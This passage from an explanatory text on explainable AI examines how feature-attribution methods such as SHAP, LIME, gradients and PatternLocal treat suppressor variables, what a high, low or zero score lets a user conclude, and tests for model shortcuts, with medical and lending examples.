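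*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that various methods give in a problem much like the one with two sensors. Gradients, LIME, both versions of SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. So did counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the prediction.

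The table shows the results of applying some of these methods to the perfect model x₁ − x₂, for a patient who has the disease and whose noise is d = 2. Her readings are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, so the output is 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal SHAP, or integrated gradients from a baseline of zero | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Permutation importance (loss of accuracy, all patients) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
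| Pattern (covariance with the output, all patients) | 1 | 0 |

The last method, Pattern, comes from earlier work by Haufe and others on brain imaging. It measures how each feature varies with the model's output in real data, without using the model's weights. The perfect model's output is s, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ scores zero. Two other methods that passed the test also use the relationships between features in the data. They average the model's output over cases that share one feature's value and check whether this average changes with the value.

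Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 64-pixel images with a signal in the two left corners and a distractor, unrelated to the label, in the two upper corners. A linear model could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect accuracy, Pattern separated the signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME and permutation importance reached an AUROC of only about 0.6, little better than guessing. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left corner, which contained only signal and background noise.

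This test treats the pixels associated with the label as the right answer, and those are the pixels Pattern estimates. It shows that the other methods are poor at finding such pixels, but it is not evidence that they misdescribe the model, which depended heavily on the upper right corner.

### Why suppressors should score zero

Haufe and colleagues give three reasons, based on what people want from explanations.

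In diagnosis, for example, a doctor who sees a high score on a feature that has nothing to do with the disease may reject an excellent model. Engineers may also change the model so that it no longer uses the feature. Clark and colleagues warn that if a network uses an uninformative watermark to clean up the picture, stopping it from doing so could needlessly reduce its performance.

The danger is greatest with protected attributes such as sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. An auditor who sees a high score for sex may conclude that the model uses sex as a risk factor and have that feature removed. In the sensor example, the perfect model's output is uncorrelated with the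 noise d, but the output of the model without x₂ has a correlation of 0.89 with d. Removing sex from the medical model could similarly make its output depend more on sex.

Another reason is scientific discovery. Researchers who look for the brain region behind a disease may be misled if the model uses an unaffected region to remove noise from the affected one. Even the direction of a score can mislead. *cc-Shapley* gives an example in which a model diagnoses diabetes from blood glucose G in patients who may have eaten breakfast:

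G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U.

Here C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. With C = 60, a reading of 129 is halfway between the values expected with and without diabetes, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. With C = 10, the same reading is 40 points above the value expected for a healthy patient, and the probability rises to 99.8%. With C = 110, it equals the value expected for a healthy patient, and the probability falls below 0.01%. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score when the breakfast contains a lot of it, and a careless reader could infer that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

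The last reason concerns the choice of interventions. Changing a suppressor can change the model's output, but it doesn't affect the patient's disease. Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to recommend such a change as a way to improve the real outcome.

### Why an explanation should report them

The best published case for highlighting suppressors predates the requirement that rules it out. Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that explanations should be "true to the model" in most applications, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. In their example, a bank turns down a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what she would have to change to get the loan. The answer depends on the bank's model. If the model uses a suppressor, changing the suppressor may get her the loan, even if it does not make her more likely to repay.

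The sensor example also suggests an argument about safety. If the second sensor fails and always reads zero, the perfect model's accuracy drops from 100% to 69%. If the sensor picks up unrelated noise of the same strength, accuracy drops to 64%, which is worse than without the sensor. Anyone who can alter x₂ can produce any prediction they want. An engineer whose attribution method gave x₂ a score of zero would have no reason to protect this sensor, and might remove it to save money.

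Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can meet every need. But they doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. If the electrical noise rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same. In this sense the perfect model is insensitive to the noise, and it would be odd to say that its decision is based on the noise.

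The two sides consider different kinds of change. A change in the noise itself alters both readings but not the output, whereas a change only in the value the model receives for x₂ does alter the output. The definition of a used feature concerns the second kind, which a broken sensor, a data-entry error or an attack can cause. The statistical association property suits someone who wants to learn about the disease, but an attribution of zero for x₂ is an error for someone who needs to know what the model depends on.

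The critics are still right about diagnosis, because an inspector cannot tell from a high score whether the model uses a feature as a shortcut or as a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* suggests keeping only features that the model uses and that are also associated with the label. Showing all the model's scores and marking which features are associated with the label would be safer. The inspector would then see that the model depends on x₂ and that x₂ alone does not predict the label.

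### Telling a suppressor from exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a problem for the property itself, which requires a score of zero for both coin flips, so neither can be used to explain a perfect model. *cc-Shapley*, which Haufe co-wrote, accepts that judging each feature on its own is insufficient. Its printed example, the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1, does not prove this, because each variable is informative alone, since the product is 0 whenever either variable is 0. The argument works if the values are −1 and 1, because the product is then a form of exclusive-or.

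*cc-Shapley* proposes keeping the Shapley formula but using knowledge of causes. When it measures how much a feature adds to a set of other features, it treats those others as if someone had set their values by hand. A glucose reading set by hand no longer reflects the patient's diabetes or breakfast, so knowing the breakfast adds nothing and carbohydrates score zero. Glucose gets the credit for the benefit of correcting for breakfast. In exclusive-or, setting one flip by hand leaves the other just as useful, so both flips get a score.

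This is a sensible way to separate the two cases, but it requires a causal diagram, which is rarely available and hardly makes sense for pixels. The scores also describe how the features relate to the label, without reference to any particular model.

König and colleagues separate the cases without a causal diagram. They measure the predictive power of a set of features as the fraction of the label's variance that the best prediction from those features explains. For the two sensors, x₁ alone explains 20%, x₂ alone explains 0% and both together explain 100%, so removing x₂ lowers the explained variance by 80 percentage points. To find out why, they fit the best model that adds up one function of each feature. Whatever this model cannot reproduce is due to interaction, and the rest of the 80 points is due to dependence between the features.

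| Feature | Loss when removed | Standalone part | Interaction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor x₂ | 80 points | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Either coin flip | 100 points | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The difference x₁ − x₂ is already a sum of one function per feature, so the suppressor's whole contribution comes from its dependence on x₁. In exclusive-or, the best such sum is a constant, so the whole contribution comes from interaction. A single score would not distinguish these two cases. But like *cc-Shapley*, the method explains the best possible prediction, and an engineer's model may be much less accurate.

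### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to remove suppressors from the explanation of a particular model. Pattern works for linear models and gives one set of scores for the whole dataset. Their method, PatternLocal, extends it to single predictions of nonlinear models:

1. Divide the input into features, such as the segments of an image.
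2. Use LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient to find a weighted sum w · x that approximates the model near the input.
3. Take the real training cases and give more weight to those that are similar to the input.
4. Compute the weighted sum ỹ = w · x for each of these cases.
5. Score each feature by how closely it varies with ỹ among them:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ).

The constant λ keeps the scores stable when there are few similar cases. Step 5 uses the approximation's output instead of the true label because the aim is still to explain the model. LIME samples features independently, which breaks the relationships between them that real training cases preserve. For the perfect sensor model, w is (1, −1) and ỹ equals s. If all cases count equally and λ is 0, the scores are 1 and 0.

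Gjølbye and colleagues also give a nonlinear example, in which

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

and the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂. Ordinary local methods give the suppressor x₃ a score, while PatternLocal gives it zero and keeps the scores of x₁ and x₂. This seems the right result, but it doesn't satisfy the statistical association property. The label is a form of exclusive-or, so x₁ and x₂ are also independent of it.

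#### When the neighbourhood is small

They derive the zero for x₃ for a neighbourhood of any width, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. These differ from the covariances among cases close to the input. The two-sensor example shows the effect if the signal s also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation 1, and the weights in step 3 follow a bell curve with standard deviation h. The score of the suppressor is then

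4 / (4 + h²)

times as large as that of x₁, with the opposite sign. For h = 10, this is about 4%. For h = 2, it is 50%, and for very small h the scores return to the original weights of 1 and −1. PatternLocal therefore removes suppressors only if the neighbourhood is wide, whereas a nonlinear model may need a narrow one.

#### Results on images

The main test used the XAI-TRIS benchmark, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels that combine simple shapes with noise. In some versions the noise was smooth, so background pixels could help a model remove noise from the shapes. All the networks were more than 90% accurate. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the exclusive-or task and in most versions of a task with moving, rotating shapes. With smooth noise and moving shapes, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better.

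In the exclusive-or task, the label depended on whether the two shapes had the same brightness sign. Each pixel of the shapes, taken alone, was therefore independent of the label, but the benchmark counted these pixels as important. A method that satisfied the statistical association property would have had to produce a blank map and fail the benchmark.

The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. They also measured the share of the scores outside the lesions. The table instead gives the share inside, first for all scores and then only for scores above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

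| Method | Distance, all scores | Share in lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share in lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 5% | 0.276 | 0% |

When all scores count, PatternLocal does slightly better than LIME and worse than the edge detector. When only the highest scores count, it has the shortest distance of all the methods. Integrated gradients still puts a much larger share inside the lesions, though this varies widely between scans. The paper's statement that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on the two benchmarks is therefore wrong for the scans. PatternLocal falls short partly because it scored whole segments, which can be larger than a lesion.

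The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on validation images for which they knew the right answer. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut cannot do this and would have to choose the width of the neighbourhood some other way.

#### What PatternLocal gives up

PatternLocal measures how much of a feature remains visible in the output, which can be the opposite of how much the model uses the feature. The next table shows the results of step 5 for the four sensor models, again with equal weights for all cases and λ = 0.

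| Fraction of x₂ subtracted | Accuracy | Gradient share of x₂ | PatternLocal share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0% | 44% |
| Half | 84% | 33% | 40% |
| Three quarters | 98% | 43% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The first model does not use x₂, yet PatternLocal gives x₂ 44% of the total attribution because the model's output still contains the noise. This breaks the dummy axiom because x₂ is correlated with a feature the model uses, which is also why conditional SHAP can break it. The last model depends on x₂ for its perfect accuracy, but PatternLocal gives x₂ no attribution.

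The share of x₂ falls to zero as accuracy rises, as Zhou and colleagues require for F_N. But the accurate model uses x₂, so PatternLocal fails the requirement to cover the features a model uses. An engineer who relied on its scores might disconnect the second sensor when the model needs it, and would worry about that sensor when the model ignores it.

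## What a high, low or zero score lets a user conclude

An engineer who disconnects a sensor because it scored zero is using an attribution to predict how the model will behave. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing for a group of methods that includes marginal SHAP and integrated gradients.

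### The same score for opposite behaviour

The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, which is the average output for marginal SHAP and the output at the baseline for integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. In such a model, a feature's SHAP score is therefore its function's value at the input minus that function's average.

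Raising a feature that has a positive score can lower the output, even in some linear models, although people often take a positive score to mean that the output would rise. If the output falls by 1 for each unit increase in x, then x scores +1 when it is one unit below its average. A user who knows the average can correct for this by reversing the sign of the score whenever x is below average.

The correction doesn't work for curved functions. Take

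f(x) = x² − x,

with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average output is −1/6. At x = 0.1 and at x = 0.9 the score is about 0.077, but raising x lowers the output in the first case and raises it in the second. The sign of the score is wrong for half of all inputs, and with the correction it is wrong for 58%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for functions of the form a·xⁿ − x the sign can be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

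A more sophisticated rule for reading the scores would not help either. The table shows five models of the same feature, all explained at x = 0.75.

| Output for x of 0.5 or more | Output for x below 0.5 | Score at x = 0.75 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 0.25 | Output rises |
| −x | −x − 1 | 0.25 | Output falls |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| x | x + 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |
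| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Someone who sees only the input and a score of 0.25 has to give the same answer for the first two models. If she answers "rises" with probability p, she is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. Her average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as if she ignored the score and tossed a coin. The last two rows show the same problem for a score of zero.

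### Why flexible models make this unavoidable

The argument requires some reference inputs to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as the values below 0.5 do here. It also requires the class of possible models to contain functions that are identical near the input but differ elsewhere.

Linear models do not meet the second assumption. Their slope is the same everywhere, so a user can infer the slope near x from the score, unless x is exactly average. But a neural network with ReLU units can join straight pieces in almost any arrangement, so it can closely copy the functions in the table by using a steep ramp in place of each jump. More samples or better software would not help, because the scores in the table are already exact. They depend on what the model does at the reference inputs, while the user wants to know what it does near x.

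This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave conditional SHAP to future work.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems don't apply to it, and it directly shows how a slight increase in x would change the output. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that gradients are uninformative for functions made of flat steps, such as decision trees. A decision tree's gradient is zero at almost every input, whichever features the tree uses, so a zero score is correct but gives the user no new information.

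### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and running the model repeatedly to answer it. A bank might ask whether a 10% higher income would raise an applicant's estimated chance of repaying. This takes two runs, one with the current income and one with the higher income. If the bank wants to know whether any smaller increase would lower the estimate, it can also run the model on twenty incomes in between.

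Questions about many features at once require many more runs of the model. The bound in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* implies about 20,000 runs for ten features, and this grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test all combinations of pixels in an X-ray this way. A finite number of runs can also miss a narrow jump in the output between two tested values, unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

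### What a zero proves for each method

Many methods give a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, but a zero may not mean that the model ignores the feature. For each method, Raskutti and colleagues ask which kind of irrelevance it aims to detect and whether a zero proves that the feature is irrelevant in that sense. Their answers apply to exact scores, without sampling error.

| Method | Irrelevance that guarantees a zero | What a zero proves |
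|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No effect near the input | The slope is zero at the input |
| Integrated gradients | No effect along the path from the baseline | The effects along the path add up to zero |
| Shapley scores based on interventions | No effect on the expected output, whichever other features are set | The effects average zero |
| Partial dependence | No effect on the average output | The same |
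| Mutual information | Independence of the label | The same |
| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | No loss for the best model of the chosen type when it lacks the feature | The same |

Partial dependence sets a feature to one value in every case, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. A flat curve counts as a zero score. Mutual information measures how much a feature and the label depend on each other, without using a model. LOCO trains one model with the feature and another without it, and compares their errors.

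Effects of opposite sign can cancel in any method that averages or adds them. If a model computes x₁ × x₂, and x₂ is independent of x₁ and averages zero, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, although x₁ changes the output whenever x₂ is not zero. Marginal SHAP does better here, giving each feature half of the product if x₁ also averages zero. But cancellation also led SHAP to give a score of zero to the honours status that decided a student's prediction.

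Integrated gradients gives x a score of zero for f(x) = x(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The slope falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the path, so its positive and negative values cancel, even though the output rises to 0.25 halfway along before falling back to 0. Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation for Shapley scores based on interventions, though they do not claim it is common in practice.

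If two features are near copies, a model predicts almost as well without one of them, so LOCO gives both a score close to zero, even though removing both could make its predictions much worse. Raskutti and colleagues observed this in simulated data with 18 features, 12 of which were noise. LOCO's scores for the near copies were so small that estimation error made them indistinguishable from the scores for noise.

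Shapley scores that explain prediction error can be positive for a feature that adds no information to the others. Suppose the first of three measurements influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third influences the label directly. The first adds nothing once the third is known, but it can help predict the label when the third is missing. The Shapley formula averages over both cases, so the first receives a positive score. A hospital that already takes the third measurement would waste money if it kept paying for the first because of this score.

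MinShap, a recent variant, scores a feature by its smallest contribution instead of its average contribution. In the simulations, it correctly gave zero to the earlier features in such chains. When the label depended only on interactions, as in exclusive-or, it gave zero to every feature, because no feature was informative on its own.

### How often low-scoring features matter

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) measured how well scores predict a model's response to changes. A metamorphic test checks whether two results are related as they should be, without needing to know the right answer. For instance, changing a feature with a score near zero should leave the prediction about the same.

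Researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices (eight features) and red wine quality (eleven). They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. For 50 inputs from each dataset, they computed SHAP and LIME scores, shifted individual features by a fixed amount, and recorded what changed.

| How often the scores failed | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
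|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low-scoring feature changed the prediction or the explanation beyond the tolerance | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top feature did not move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| The effects of the top two features were not in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The figure in the first row was 100% for random scores, so SHAP and LIME clearly contain information. But about three in ten features that a user might dismiss as irrelevant still had an effect. The last row shows that high scores also need careful reading, because a feature with twice the score of another often does not have twice the effect.

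Spieker and colleagues caution that these failures do not prove the scores wrong. All the features may matter, and a ranking still has to put one of them last. A low-ranked feature may also interact with others for certain inputs. The results depend on the size of the shift, and some of the shifted inputs may be unrealistic.

SHAP can fail these tests even when its scores are correct. In a linear model, a feature whose value is near its average gets a score close to zero, but changing that value still changes the prediction. The figures fairly measure how far a low score misleads someone who wants to know what a change would do, but they are not an error rate for SHAP's calculations.

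### Accurate models with different scores

Even a correct attribution describes only one model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP rankings in pairs on test cases where all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

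One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For defendants whom both a tree-based model and a logistic regression rated high-risk, the main feature was prior convictions in the tree-based model, with 38% of the attribution, and age in the logistic regression, with 42%. In a dataset on adults' incomes, the tree-based model's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for discrimination might investigate the logistic regression and pass the tree-based model.

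Even where the models agreed on the class, one could have given it a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. The logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, averaging 79% against 82–83% for the others.

Some of the disagreement may come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between the two average correlations was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Another experiment found perfect agreement within a model class, but for trees it compared XGBoost only with itself under different random seeds, so it does not show that different tree-based models agree.

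Despite these objections, a correct attribution has to differ between two models when they predict about equally well but use different features. Even if age matters most to one logistic regression, it doesn't follow that age is the best predictor of reoffending, let alone a cause of it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that the problem has no complete solution when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two models are equally good, but one relies more on income and the other more on education. A ranking that puts income first is unfaithful to the second model. A ranking that changes with the model is unstable, and one that leaves the two features unordered is incomplete. The proof requires only that equally good models with such opposite orders exist.

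A researcher who wants to learn about the data can train several good models and report only what their attributions share. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models for a given case. When the average among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, but only 34% of the time when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds were derived and tested on the same datasets, so they may not carry over to others.

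Agreement can also be an artefact of the attribution method. On the wine data, LIME gave nearly all 27 models the same top feature for every input, while SHAP found different top features in 12% of the pairs. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether one feature really dominated or LIME failed to detect differences between the models. If every model uses the same suppressor, their attributions will agree on a feature not associated with the label.

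### A dry run with a known answer

The dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend tests an attribution method on models that have to use a known feature. For the X-ray timestamp, it could go as follows:

1. Give the images random labels, and add a timestamp only to those labelled "cancer".
2. Train a model of the same design as the real one, and confirm on held-out images that its accuracy is far above 50%.
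3. Compute the attributions for images with and without the timestamp, and check whether the corner stands out in both.
4. Repeat the test with the original labels and timestamps on randomly chosen images, and check that the corner does not stand out once the model ignores it.

The last step tests the requirement that attributions not highlight uninformative features. This test matters because several methods highlighted a watermark on photographs of cats and dogs about equally whether or not it had been informative in training. The developers can confirm that the model ignores the timestamp by adding and removing it and checking that the outputs don't change.

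Training takes the most computation, because three kinds of artefact, two versions of the data and five random starting points already require 30 models. Developers of a very large model would probably have to test a smaller one of similar design and hope that the results carry over.

A failed dry run is more informative than a successful one. If a method misses the timestamp when the model's whole accuracy depends on it, users have little reason to trust it with a weaker shortcut. A successful run shows only that the method can find this kind of artefact when the model relies on it completely, but the real model may use the timestamp only for a few difficult patients.

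Developers can make the dry run more realistic by keeping most of the original labels, but the correct attribution share is then less certain, because the model may also use medical features.

### Changing a suspected feature

Once someone suspects that the model relies on the timestamp, the most direct test is to add or remove it and compare the model's outputs. This requires two runs per image and no training. The result is easy to understand, for example that removing the timestamp lowered the estimated probability of cancer by 20 percentage points on average. Comparing probabilities is better than comparing predicted classes, since a large change in probability may leave the class the same.

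The test can only find artefacts that someone has thought to look for, but a high score can suggest what to test, though it proves little on its own. A feature with a low score should still be tested if there is another reason to suspect it, such as a known difference between the hospitals' scanners.

Seeing no change also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. If removing the timestamp from 300 randomly chosen images changes no predictions, removing it could still change up to 1% of predictions overall, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an image contains both a timestamp and a hospital tag, and the model needs only one of them, the engineer has to remove both to see an effect. With ten suspected artefacts, there are 45 pairs to test.

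A change in the output can also be misleading if the edit leaves a visible patch and the model reacts to that patch. Replacing the timestamp with ordinary background from a similar image reduces this risk. Swapping timestamps between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with laterality markers, avoids empty patches. Neither test shows whether relying on the timestamp is harmful, since it could be a suppressor that makes the model more accurate. To find out, the engineer needs labelled images from a hospital where the timestamp has a different relation to cancer.

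### Saying which kind of relevance is meant

A statement such as "sex is irrelevant to this lending model" can be true in one sense and false in another. Raskutti and colleagues show that several standard definitions of fairness correspond to different kinds of irrelevance. Three possible meanings need three different tests:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model ignores the sex entered on the form | Change the entry, leave everything else the same, and compare outputs |
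| Decisions are independent of sex | Compare approval rates for men and women |
| Decisions are independent of sex among people with the same true outcome | Compare approval rates separately for those who repay and those who default |

A model that never receives an applicant's sex passes the first test automatically, but it can still fail the second if it uses occupation or another feature that differs between men and women. No attribution score can replace all three tests, and if an auditor reports only that sex scored zero, readers can't tell which claim she is making.

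Being specific can require data the auditor doesn't have. The third test requires the true outcome for every applicant, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans.
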